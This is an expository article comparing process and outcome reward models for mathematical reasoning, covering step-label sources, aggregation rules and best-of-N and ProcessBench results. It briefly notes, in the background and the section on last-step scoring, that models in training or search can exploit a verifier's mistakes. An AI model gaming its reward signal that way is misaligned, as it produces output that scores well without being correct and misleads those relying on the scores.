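# Process Reward Models as Outcome Scorers, and Outcome Reward Models as Step Scorers

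## Background: scoring steps, scoring answers and measuring both

Large language models usually solve a mathematics problem by writing out their working line by line and stating an answer at the end. The working often contains mistakes, and a model that attempts the same problem twice may reach two different answers. Researchers therefore train a second model, a verifier, to judge whether a solution, or part of one, is correct. (The more common name is "reward model", because verifiers can also supply the rewards when a language model learns by trial and error.)

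Verifiers come in two kinds. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from one label per solution, which usually records whether the final answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) learns to give a score after each step. Role transfer means using a PRM to score whole solutions or final answers, or an ORM to score steps. Researchers routinely do the first by combining a PRM's step scores into a single number and using it to pick answers. Some have done the second by running ORMs on unfinished solutions and treating the output as a judgement of the steps. Whether the transfer works depends on what each model has learned to predict, which is less obvious than the names suggest.

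### One solution, scored two ways

Take a short algebra problem from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023). The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? A correct solution runs:

1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
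5. So 5x = 6x − 14.
6. So x = 14.

Each line is a step. No deep principle determines where a step ends, and researchers commonly split the model's text at double line breaks. The prefix at line 4 is the problem together with lines 1 to 4. A PRM gives this solution six scores, one per prefix. Its score for line 4 cannot depend on line 5, because line 5 is not yet part of the input. An ORM gives one score to the finished solution.

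The two differ in their labels more than in their machinery. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, write both as classifiers with the same loss. If the verifier outputs a probability p and the label is y (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), the loss is

$$\ell(p,y) = -\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right].$$

For an ORM, p is the score of the whole solution and y records whether the final answer is correct. A PRM has one such term per prefix, each with its own label, and its loss is the average of these terms up to the first wrong step.

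In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained an ORM, which they called a verifier, to predict after every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the finished solution's answer would be right. This version learned more slowly at first but ended up better than one that predicted only at the end. Lightman and colleagues trained their ORM the same way and used only the prediction at the last token. An ORM of this type therefore outputs a number at every step, but users normally keep only the last one.

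Either kind of verifier can be discriminative or generative. A discriminative verifier outputs a score directly. A generative verifier writes out a check and then gives a verdict, such as "Yes" or "No", and the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Generative scoring can take much more compute, since Lee and colleagues average this score over 10 or 16 sampled checks. In the comparisons surveyed in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), generative verifiers typically beat discriminative ones built on the same base model, at least at selecting answers.

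### What verifiers are for

The simplest use of a verifier is to choose among sampled solutions. Cobbe and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions to each test problem in GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems released with their paper. For each problem, they returned the solution with the highest verifier score. This improved results about as much as a solving model 30 times larger would have.

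A verifier can also guide a search. The solving model proposes several next steps, the verifier scores each, and the model continues from the best. The third use is in reinforcement learning, where the verifier scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward after every step and raised its GSM8K accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1%. The same model reached 81.8% when an ORM gave a single reward at the end of each solution.

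Training rewards demand more of a verifier than selection does. A simple check of the final answer gives a reliable but sparse reward, with no information about which steps helped. PRMs give denser feedback, but they are learned models. *VeriGate* (2026) lists the common concerns that they can be biased or badly calibrated, and that a model in training can exploit them.

Choosing among finished samples requires one score per solution, while guiding a search requires scores for unfinished solutions. Whether a verifier serves as an outcome scorer or a step scorer therefore depends on how it is used, not on the labels it was trained on.

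### Four quantities that a score might estimate

A number attached to a step can mean several different things, and much of the confusion about PRMs comes from running them together.

- Step correctness: whether this step is correct.
- Prefix correctness: whether all steps so far are correct.
- Value: the probability that a given model, continuing from this prefix, reaches the correct final answer.
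- Outcome: whether the final answer of the finished solution is correct.

Let $c_t$ be 1 if step t is correct and 0 otherwise. Prefix correctness is the product $z_t = c_1 c_2 \cdots c_t$, which drops to 0 at the first wrong step and stays there. Value is $V_\pi(t)$, where π is the model that continues the solution. The outcome is y. Step correctness, prefix correctness and the outcome depend only on the written text, whereas value also depends on π, so the same prefix can have quite different values for a strong model and a weak one. Once the final answer is written, nothing is left to continue, so value equals the outcome.

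Every label is 1 for the flawless solution above, but the labels differ once a solution contains an error. Suppose a model writes lines 1 to 5 correctly, then makes a sign error and concludes that x = −14. Most models would have reached the correct answer from line 5, but the outcome here is wrong.

Suppose instead that line 5 reads "5x = 6x − 7", because the model multiplied only the first term in the bracket. Line 6 then follows with x = 7. The model checks this answer, finds that 7/14 is 1/2 and not 2/5, corrects line 5 and ends with x = 14. The outcome is right even though prefix correctness has been 0 since line 5. A third model might make two sign errors that cancel, writing "5x = 6x + 14" and then "x = 14".

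| Point in the solution | Step correct? | All steps so far correct? | Value | Final answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5x = 6x − 14", before the slip to −14 | yes | yes | high | no |
| "5x = 6x − 7", before the repair | no | no | high only if the continuing model checks its work | yes |
| "x = 14", after the repair | yes | no | 1 | yes |
| "5x = 6x + 14", before the second sign error | no | no | low for most models | yes |

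The line "x = 7" is missing from the table because its step correctness is unclear. It follows from the line before, which is wrong. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a similar case and conclude that correctness after the first error is ambiguous. Many researchers avoid the problem by assuming that every step after the first wrong one is wrong too. Lee and colleagues adopt this convention in training and define the outcome label as the label of the last step. Taken literally, the two conventions together rule out a right answer after a wrong step, but their diagram of the different verifiers shows such a solution.

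The gap between step correctness and prefix correctness can be wide. *Hard2Verify* (2025) contains human labels for 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that leading models of that year wrote for open-ended problems at the frontier of mathematics. More than half of the steps by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

Solutions in which a model corrects its own error are harder to settle with a definition. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a chain of reasoning as correct if and only if every step is correct, but this rule fails once a model can backtrack, as its appendix notes. The paper's remedy is to remove whatever the model has retracted and judge only what remains. Existing PRMs do not do this. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) built two sets of solutions that all reach the right answer, one with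 no wrong steps and one in which the model errs and then corrects itself. The PRM released by Alibaba's Qwen team accepted 98% of the clean solutions and 88% of the repaired ones, while the Math-Shepherd PRM accepted 79% and 27%. Yang and colleagues count rejections of repaired solutions as failures, which is right if the PRM is supposed to predict the outcome. But a PRM that is supposed to report prefix correctness should reject those solutions.

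Process and outcome scores can also disagree outside mathematics. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a program that operates a web browser for a user. The program finds the correct product, but a login wall outside its control stops it from adding the item to the cart. It earns full marks for process and fails on outcome.

### Where step labels come from

Outcome labels are easy to produce because a program can compare the final answer with a reference. Step labels take more effort, and their three usual sources estimate different quantities.

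The first step labels came from human annotators. In the DeepMind study *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Every step before it was labelled "correct" and every later step "incorrect", so the label is prefix correctness by construction. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions and released them as PRM800K. Their annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral and, in most of the collection, stopped at the first negative. Where they stopped, step correctness and prefix correctness are the same on every labelled step, because all the earlier steps had already passed.

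Even human labels reflect value to some extent. DeepMind's instructions defined a major mistake as either a step with incorrect information or one after which the solver could not reach the correct solution "without undoing that step". A true statement would therefore count as a major mistake if it led to a dead end.

Monte Carlo labels need no annotators. Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label line 4 of the algebra problem, they would have a model continue from that prefix several times (eight, in their experiments) and compare each final answer with 14. The soft label is the fraction that match. The hard label is 1 if any of them does. With K continuations,

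$$\text{soft} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*], \qquad \text{hard} = \max_{k}\,\mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*],$$

where $a_k$ is the answer of continuation k and $a^*$ the reference answer. The soft label is a direct estimate of value. The hard label estimates something more lenient, roughly whether value is above zero: it comes out as 1 with probability $1-(1-V)^K$. If a model recovers from a wrong step only a quarter of the time, eight continuations will still label that step "correct" nine times in ten.

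In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in a test portion of PRM800K. Across seven models used to generate the continuations, the labels agreed on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. They attribute the disagreement to wrong steps that the model later repairs and right steps that it follows with mistakes, both of which appear in the algebra example. When they used a second model to discard continuations that had reached the answer by correcting the step in question, agreement for one of the weakest labellers rose from 61.0% to between 68% and 71%. Most of the disagreement remains, either because repairs cause only part of it or because the second model misses many of them.

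The labels also depend on the choice of continuing model. Yang and colleagues labelled 1,000 solutions with two different continuing models and got the same hard label on 79% of steps, with less agreement on longer solutions. This disagreement is a defect if the label is supposed to record step correctness, but it is expected if the label records value. The method also takes considerable compute. Labelling about a million steps took them some 23,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

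The third source is a stronger language model as judge. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model verify each solution step by step. Such a judge estimates correctness rather than value. If it is told to stop at the first error, as is usual, it estimates prefix correctness. Yang and colleagues instead told their judge to mark a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake and right if it corrects the mistake or starts afresh without error, so their labels measure step correctness. In either case, the judge's mistakes end up in the labels, and outside mathematics there may be little to check the labels against.

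Two models both called PRMs may have learned to predict different things, as a footnote in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out. Zhang and colleagues go further and say that training on Monte Carlo labels in effect builds a value model into the PRM.

### Two tests

Best-of-N, the older test, measures a verifier by the answers it picks. A fixed model writes N solutions to each problem, the verifier scores them all, and a program checks the final answer of the highest-scoring one. A PRM needs an aggregation rule, such as multiplying the step scores, to give each solution a single score. The result is the percentage of problems for which the chosen answer is correct.

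That percentage means little without two others. The baseline is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among the N and needs no verifier. The ceiling is the share of problems for which any of the N answers is correct, since a verifier can only choose among those answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. Averaged over seven benchmarks, majority voting scored 66.2% and the ceiling was 74.7%, so a verifier could improve on majority voting by at most 8.5 points. On GSM8K the largest possible gain was 1.4 points, from 96.7% to 98.1%. Small differences between verifiers on this test are somewhat suspect, and the result also depends heavily on which model generated the solutions.

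ProcessBench tests the steps directly. Zheng and colleagues, also at Qwen, took problems from four public sets: GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), and the mostly harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions. Another model then moved the line breaks to more sensible places, because some solutions were split into many fragments and others into a few long paragraphs. The team chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers for each set, 3,400 solutions in all.

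Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then looked for the earliest error in each solution. Three annotators checked each one at first, and if they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth until three agreed. The team dropped about 30% of solutions because three annotators never agreed. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that contain an error, the first three annotators were unanimous only 47.8% of the time, so the human labels are also judgements.

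Each test case is labelled with the position of the first wrong step, counted from 0, or −1 if there is none. In one example, the third step of a solution claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), when the two have opposite signs, so the label is 2. To get a position from a PRM's step scores, the tester sets a threshold and takes the first step that scores below it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5. For models that output raw scores, Zheng and colleagues tuned the threshold on the GSM8K problems.

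The summary figure is F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds the first wrong step, and a verifier that flags the wrong line gets no credit. The other is the share of fully correct solutions that it passes. A PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd data found 4.0% of the errors in the Omni-MATH problems and passed 95.0% of the correct solutions:

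$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 4.0 \times 95.0}{4.0 + 95.0} = \frac{760}{99} \approx 7.7.$$

An ordinary average would have been 49.5, which looks respectable even though the model accepts nearly every solution. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two accuracies, and it would be 0 for a verifier that accepted every solution.

While building ProcessBench, annotators found errors in 3.5% of the solutions with a correct final answer for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. This rate rose with the difficulty of the benchmark for every model that Zheng and colleagues used. Those were open models from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

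Best-of-N therefore checks the outcome, while ProcessBench checks prefix correctness, and the two often differ on hard problems. A verifier can do well in a role it wasn't trained for, and a good result on one test may not carry over to the other. Zhang and colleagues found that the two tests rank the same models differently. Best-of-N counts the solution that reaches 14 through two cancelling sign errors as a success, though it would teach a student bad algebra. As Uesato and colleagues observe, wrong answers are easy to filter out, while bad reasoning behind a right answer is much harder to catch, and catching it requires a verifier that actually judges the steps.

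## Turning step scores into one score for a solution

Best-of-N needs one number per solution, but a PRM gives one per step. The aggregation rule closes that gap, and the choice of rule can decide which solution wins. Suppose a PRM scores three solutions to the same problem as follows:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 on each of ten steps | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
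| B | 0.90, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.30, 0.60, 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

B has the highest product, A the highest minimum and C the highest last score. Which solution to prefer depends on what the scores estimate.

### What each rule assumes

Suppose first that each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that every earlier step is. In the notation used above for step correctness ($c_t$) and prefix correctness ($z_t$), the score is $s_t = P(c_t = 1 \mid z_{t-1} = 1)$. The chain rule of probability then gives

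$$P(\text{all } T \text{ steps correct}) = P(z_T = 1) = s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_T.$$

The steps need not be independent, since each score is conditional on the earlier steps. Lee and colleagues use the same derivation in the theoretical part of their paper. On this reading, B is the best choice because it has a 69% chance of containing no error, compared with 60% for A. A's steps are individually more likely to be correct, but there are ten of them, and each would have to score about 0.963 for A to match B.

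The product tends to be lower for longer solutions, which is fair if the step scores are accurate, because ten steps offer more chances to go wrong than three. Accurate scores also make the product independent of where the line breaks fall. If a step with a 0.90 chance of being correct is split into two shorter steps, their scores multiply to 0.90 again (roughly 0.95 × 0.95), whereas the minimum rises from 0.90 to 0.95. But real scores are not accurate. If a PRM never scores a trivial line above 0.98, twenty such lines lower a solution's score by at least 33%. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the product creates a slight bias against solutions with more steps.

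Whether a PRM's scores have this meaning depends on its training. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs only on steps up to the first wrong one. The steps before each labelled step were therefore almost always sound, so the PRM learned roughly the conditional probability needed for the product. Its scores after an error are extrapolations, but by then one low score has usually pulled the product down.

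The minimum has a looser justification. A solution is at most as likely to be entirely correct as its weakest step, so the minimum is an upper limit on that probability. It is exact if all the low scores reflect the same possible error. For example, a PRM might give a low score to a formula in line 2 and to every later line that relies on it. The product then counts that possible error once per line, while the minimum counts it only once.

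Now suppose the scores are values. C's low first score then means that most continuations from its first step would have failed, but its high last score means that the finished solution almost certainly reached the right answer. Only the last score is based on the whole solution, and at that point value and outcome are the same. C's poor start therefore no longer matters, and C is the best choice.

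Multiplying values makes little sense. On a hard problem that the solving model gets right half the time, a solution that reaches the correct answer might have values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which multiply to 0.125. The three scores of 0.5 all reflect the problem's difficulty, so the product counts that difficulty three times. Multiplication also causes repeated counting if each score estimates prefix correctness, because the last score already estimates the probability that all steps are correct.

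The rules also estimate different things. A product of step probabilities estimates whether the reasoning is sound, while a final value estimates whether the answer is right. The two should disagree when a solution reaches the right answer through flawed steps, and best-of-N favors the value because it is graded on the final answer. Even a perfect step scorer could therefore do worse on best-of-N. If every solution with a right answer in the sample had a flawed step, they would all score as low as the solutions with wrong answers, and the scores would give no basis for picking a right one.

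### The product rule and the comparison of 2023

Lightman and colleagues defined a solution's score as the product of its step scores. They also had to decide how to count neutral steps. They tested the product and the minimum by picking the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems:

| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as correct | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as wrong | 77.4% | 77.8% |

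The highest and lowest results differ by only four problems, so this is only a weak test of the derivation. A PRM that is usually confident should produce small differences, because a single step score near 0 brings both the product and the minimum close to 0.

Their main experiment compared the PRM with an ORM and with majority voting. They fine-tuned all the large models from GPT-4. The ORM did slightly better than majority voting, while the PRM beat both at every N, and its lead grew as N increased. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell a little with more samples, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the ORM scores above the correct ones.

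The team repeated the comparison on questions from AP exams, which are for advanced high-school courses in the United States, and from the AMC, a mathematics competition. These questions were published after the team had compiled the pretraining data, and the comparison used 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
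| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM does best on every exam, though the samples are small. The ORM does worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and beats it overall only because of the AMC questions.

These results made a strong case for PRMs at the time, but, as Lightman and colleagues point out, they do not isolate the effect of step labels because the PRM and ORM had different training data. The team trained the PRM on PRM800K. For that dataset, they mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored highly under the latest PRM they had during collection. Only about 14% of the collected solutions reach the correct answer. They trained the ORM on 100 ordinary samples per problem, a set roughly ten times as large that does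 not overlap with PRM800K.

Training the ORM on PRM800K alone would not have been fairer, since most of its labels would have been "incorrect". Training it on those solutions plus ordinary samples did not improve it. The PRM thus had less data, but that data was chosen to expose its mistakes. In the team's smaller experiments, choosing solutions in a similar way made training about 2.6 times as data-efficient. The ORM's labels were also flawed, because a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning is still marked correct by an answer check.

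### A PRM as a source of outcome labels

To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller models, whose base models had used about 200 times less pretraining compute, and let the large PRM stand in for the human annotators. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first wrong step;
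- one label per solution from the large PRM;
- one label per solution from a check of the final answer.

Getting one label per solution from a PRM again requires an aggregation rule, in this case a minimum rule with a cut-off. The team counted a step as wrong if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% probability of being negative, and a solution as correct only if it had no wrong steps.

When each small model picked the best of 500 solutions, the PRMs trained on step labels did best at every size of training set. The ORMs trained on the large PRM's labels came next, noticeably ahead of those trained on answer checks. This order is surprising because best-of-N is also scored by checking answers, the same criterion used to train the ORMs that did worst.

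Lightman and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps. An answer check labels these solutions correct, whereas the large PRM can label them incorrect. An ORM trained on answer checks may therefore learn to score highly reasoning that happened to work once but will usually fail on other problems.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it, because the large PRM's labels can differ from the answer check in other ways. For example, the PRM can label a convincing solution correct when its final answer is wrong. A better test would change the labels only for solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps.

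The advantage of step labels depends on which ORM is the baseline. The comparison with ORMs trained on the large PRM's labels is cleaner, because the same model supplied both sets of labels. For a solution without errors, the two kinds of label carry the same information. For a flawed one, step labels also show where the first error is, so the verifier doesn't have to infer it. Lightman and colleagues consider the ORMs trained on the large PRM's labels the more relevant baseline, but they leave the choice open, since solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps are arguably more of a problem in MATH than elsewhere.

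An ORM trained in this way learns to predict whether all the steps are correct, so it is not quite an outcome model in the usual sense. Lee and colleagues did something similar with human labels in their mathematics experiments. They gave a solution a training label of 1 only if the annotators passed every step, but they did not show the ORM which step failed.

### Scoring by the last step

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, used the last step's score instead of the product. They worked with Google's PaLM 2 on the same 500 MATH problems. A PRM trained on PRM800K worked poorly for them because even best-of-N sampling exploited its mistakes. They suspect that the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K were too unlike PaLM 2's. They therefore trained a PRM on Monte Carlo labels, and they describe its scores as estimates of value for the PaLM 2 model that writes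 the solutions. The last score worked best of the rules they tried, as the derivation predicts for value estimates.

A PRM used this way does the same job as an ORM, giving a finished solution a single score. Yet Snell and colleagues found that their PRM consistently outperformed an ORM. The last-score rule ignores all the earlier scores, so the advantage presumably arises because training on labels for unfinished solutions also helps the model judge finished ones.

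Scoring a solution by its last step has a weakness when a model searches for high-scoring solutions. In some of the team's searches, the PRM's guidance led to solutions that ended in repetitive steps with little content, and in others it led to solutions of only one or two steps. Multiplying the step scores would discourage the padding, since each additional score below 1 lowers the product, but it would favor very short solutions more.

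Snell and colleagues also added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and chose the answer with the largest total. Suppose A and B in the first table both end in 14, while C ends in −14. C has the highest last score, but the total for 14 is 0.95 + 0.90 = 1.85, and the total for −14 is only 0.98. The size of the scores matters in such a vote, as well as their order, so using the product of step scores would give long solutions little weight.

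Plain majority voting sometimes beats using a PRM to select a solution on benchmarks. *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) addresses this with a theoretical framework in which a weighted vote is optimal, though its success depends on estimating the weights well. Lightman and colleagues had weighted votes by their PRM's scores and saw no noticeable improvement.

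### Does the best rule follow from the labels?

If the derivation is right, the last score should suit PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the product or minimum should suit those trained on human or judge labels. Zhang and colleagues make this argument and report that their experiments confirm it, but their full results are more mixed. The table shows average best-of-8 accuracy over seven benchmarks, with solutions from Qwen models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The two RLHFlow models are open PRMs trained by the Math-Shepherd method. The highest figure for each PRM and solving model is in bold.

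| PRM | Step labels | 7B: last | 7B: product | 7B: minimum | 72B: last | 72B: product | 72B: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.2 | **64.5** | 68.0 | **68.1** | 68.0 |
| RLHFlow (Mistral) | Monte Carlo | 63.9 | **64.2** | 63.4 | 66.6 | **69.4** | 67.5 |
| RLHFlow (DeepSeek) | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | **64.9** | 63.5 | 67.5 | **69.3** | 67.8 |
| Qwen, Math-Shepherd data | Monte Carlo | **65.4** | 64.3 | 64.9 | 69.3 | **69.5** | 69.4 |
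| Qwen, PRM800K data | human | 64.7 | 64.9 | **65.6** | 68.6 | **69.4** | 69.2 |
| Qwen's released 7B PRM | Monte Carlo and judge agree | 66.1 | **67.6** | 67.1 | 69.5 | **69.9** | 69.7 |

The most informative comparison is between two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues built on the same Qwen model, one trained with Monte Carlo labels and the other with human labels. On the 7B model's solutions, switching from the product of the step scores to the last score raises the result from 64.3% to 65.4% for the Monte Carlo PRM and lowers it from 64.9% to 64.7% for the human-label PRM. The human labels therefore look better than the Monte Carlo labels under the product, but worse under the last score.

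There is little support beyond that pair. The last score has the highest average in only one of the eight combinations of four Monte Carlo PRMs and two solving models. On three Chinese benchmarks, it also comes first in one of eight cases. The last two rows of the table fit the derivation better, since the last score is never the best rule there. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern for a PRM trained only on judge labels.

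Much of the last score's deficit comes from MMLU STEM, a multiple-choice benchmark. With the Mistral-based RLHFlow PRM and the 72B model's solutions, the last score reached 67.1% on it and the product 83.4%. Without MMLU STEM, the last score would have had the highest average in five of the eight cases, though in two of them by less than a tenth of a point. The PRM with human labels shows a similar drop on the 72B model's solutions (71.8% against 76.6%), so Monte Carlo labels are probably not the cause. The last line of a multiple-choice solution may often do little more than name a letter, leaving the PRM little to score.

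Hard labels may also narrow the gap between the rules. The case against multiplying depends on scores tracking value, but a hard label records only whether any continuation succeeded. With eight continuations, a prefix with a value of 0.5 gets the label "correct" 99.6% of the time. The three scores of 0.5 in the hard problem above would each become about 0.996, and their product would be about 0.99, so counting the same evidence three times would do almost no harm. Hard labels cannot be the full explanation, though, because Zhang and colleagues used them for their own PRMs, including the one for which the last score ranked first.

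Lee and colleagues found only marginal differences between rules for combining step scores. They used a discriminative PRM to score the steps of solutions to MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions from 14 domains, then scored each solution by the minimum, product, mean or last of its step scores. Five models generated the solutions, 16 per question. The results for the minimum and product differed by no more than half a point for any model. For the small model SmolLM3-3B, the minimum gave 60.3%, the product 60.1%, the last score 58.6% and the mean 57.8%. For Llama-3.1-70B, all four rules gave between 71.8% and 72.7%.

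Their labels may explain why the gaps are small. A language model marked the first bad step in each training solution, and under the convention described earlier, every later step counts as wrong too. A PRM that learned this convention perfectly would score a flawed solution roughly 0.95, 0.95, 0.10, 0.10. The minimum and last score are then both 0.10 and the product is 0.01, so all three rules give the solution a low score. The mean is 0.53 because it includes the high scores from before the error, and it rises as more correct steps precede the error. Nine steps at 0.95 followed by one at 0.10 average about 0.87. This fits the results, in which the mean came last for four of the five models.

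Using the last step's score did 0.6 to 1.7 points worse than using the minimum. Training on each solution stops at the first wrong step, so the PRM is not trained to keep its scores low afterwards. If the scores rise again, only the minimum still reflects the error. The multiple-choice format may also contribute to the gap, as it perhaps did on MMLU STEM.

When two verifiers perform similarly, even the small differences between ways of combining step scores can change which one ranks higher. On the solutions from Llama-3.1-70B, the discriminative ORM scored 72.2%, while the PRM scored 72.6% using the minimum step score and 71.9% using the last.

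## Step scorers judged by the answers they pick: the Qwen study of 2025

Changing the aggregation rule usually moves a best-of-8 average by a point or so. The source of the step labels should matter more, because it determines what the scores estimate. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on different labels and tested each on both best-of-8 and ProcessBench. Among their three main PRMs, the best at picking answers was the worst at finding errors, and vice versa. They concluded that best-of-N is a poor measure of how well a PRM judges steps, and that tuning PRMs for it has produced ones that mostly judge the answer. The evidence for the first conclusion is good, but the second is much less certain.

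### Different labels on one base model

Every PRM in the comparison started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. Zhang and colleagues replaced the layer that predicts the next token with two small layers that output one score at the end of each step. They then took 860,000 solutions written by Qwen models and labelled the whole set twice.

One set had hard Monte Carlo labels from eight continuations per step, and the other had labels from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The team trained a third PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, about 264,000 samples after removing overlaps with the test problems, and a fourth on 440,000 samples from the public Math-Shepherd data.

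| Step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Majority voting, no PRM | – | 66.2 | – |

The best-of-8 column averages results on seven benchmarks, with each answer scored by the product of its step scores. In the first three rows, the higher a PRM scores on one test, the lower it scores on the other. The PRM in the Math-Shepherd row is an exception, coming last on both. No PRM in the table beats majority voting.

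Only the first two rows make a clean comparison, because those PRMs were trained on the same solutions as well as from the same base model. The human-label PRM was trained on far fewer solutions, all to MATH problems and none written by Qwen models.

### How firm the reversal is

The best-of-8 averages of the three main PRMs span one percentage point, and Minerva Math accounts for about 0.7 of it. The Monte Carlo PRM scored 41.9% on that benchmark and the human-label PRM scored 37.1%, a difference of 13 problems out of 272. Averaged over the other six benchmarks, all three PRMs score between 69.5% and 70%.

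The order also depends on the aggregation rule. Zhang and colleagues report these best-of-8 averages for the same three PRMs:

| Step labels | Minimum | Product | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| Language-model judge | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Human | 65.6 | 64.9 | 64.7 |

The Monte Carlo PRM drops from first place to last when each response is scored by its lowest step score. Using the last step's score instead, which suits value estimates, widens the PRM's original lead and puts it slightly ahead of majority voting.

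Zhang and colleagues ran both tests on eleven PRMs, including two that they later released, and found that the results were positively correlated, at about 0.84. The correlation falls to about 0.33 without the two released PRMs, which lead on both tests. Some PRMs that differ greatly in how well they judge steps pick answers equally well. One of the RLHFlow PRMs and the human-label PRM both average 64.9% on best-of-8, but their F1 scores are 26.6 and 56.5, respectively.

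Later experiments do not settle which labels work better either. Yang and colleagues also labelled one set of solutions with both methods, this time using long solutions in which the solving model often corrects itself. Best-of-8 accuracy was 78.6% with their judge labels and 75.2% with Monte Carlo labels. When a Llama model wrote the solutions, the figures were 46.6% and 38.6%.

The two studies may conflict because they used the judge differently. The judge in the later study accepted repairs, and Yang and colleagues scored each solution by its last step, so a repaired solution can still get a high score. The Qwen judge stopped at the first error, so its labels include no successful repairs.

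Yang and colleagues also trained PRMs on the two public datasets, and those results look more like a reversal. On 500 MATH problems with 64 samples each, the PRM trained on human labels picked the right answer 71.2% of the time, and the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels did so 75.8% of the time. But the two had the same F1 on a test of individual steps.

Xie and colleagues found that step scoring and answer selection can improve together. Correcting the noise in Monte Carlo labels raised their PRM's average F1 on steps by up to 27 points and its best-of-N accuracy by 3.2–5.6%.

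In these results, differences in error-finding that are obvious on ProcessBench barely appear in best-of-8 scores, but this does not show that a better step scorer picks worse answers.

### False alarms on hard problems

Part of the disagreement between the tests has a simple explanation that Zhang and colleagues do not discuss. Each F1 score combines two accuracies, which look very different when separated. Each cell below gives the percentage of flawed solutions in which the PRM found the first error, followed by the percentage of fully correct solutions that it passed.

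| Step labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 62.3 / 91.2 | 35.2 / 71.9 | 12.7 / 41.3 | 12.1 / 54.4 |
| Language-model judge | 44.0 / 99.0 | 33.5 / 94.8 | 24.7 / 97.1 | 22.3 / 95.4 |
| Human | 53.1 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 |

On MATH, the Monte Carlo PRM finds slightly more errors than the judge-label PRM but rejects far more correct solutions. On OlympiadBench, it rejects more than half of the correct solutions. A PRM that has learned value would behave like this. If a problem is too hard for the model that continues the solutions, all eight continuations may fail even from a correct first line, and that line is then labeled "wrong".

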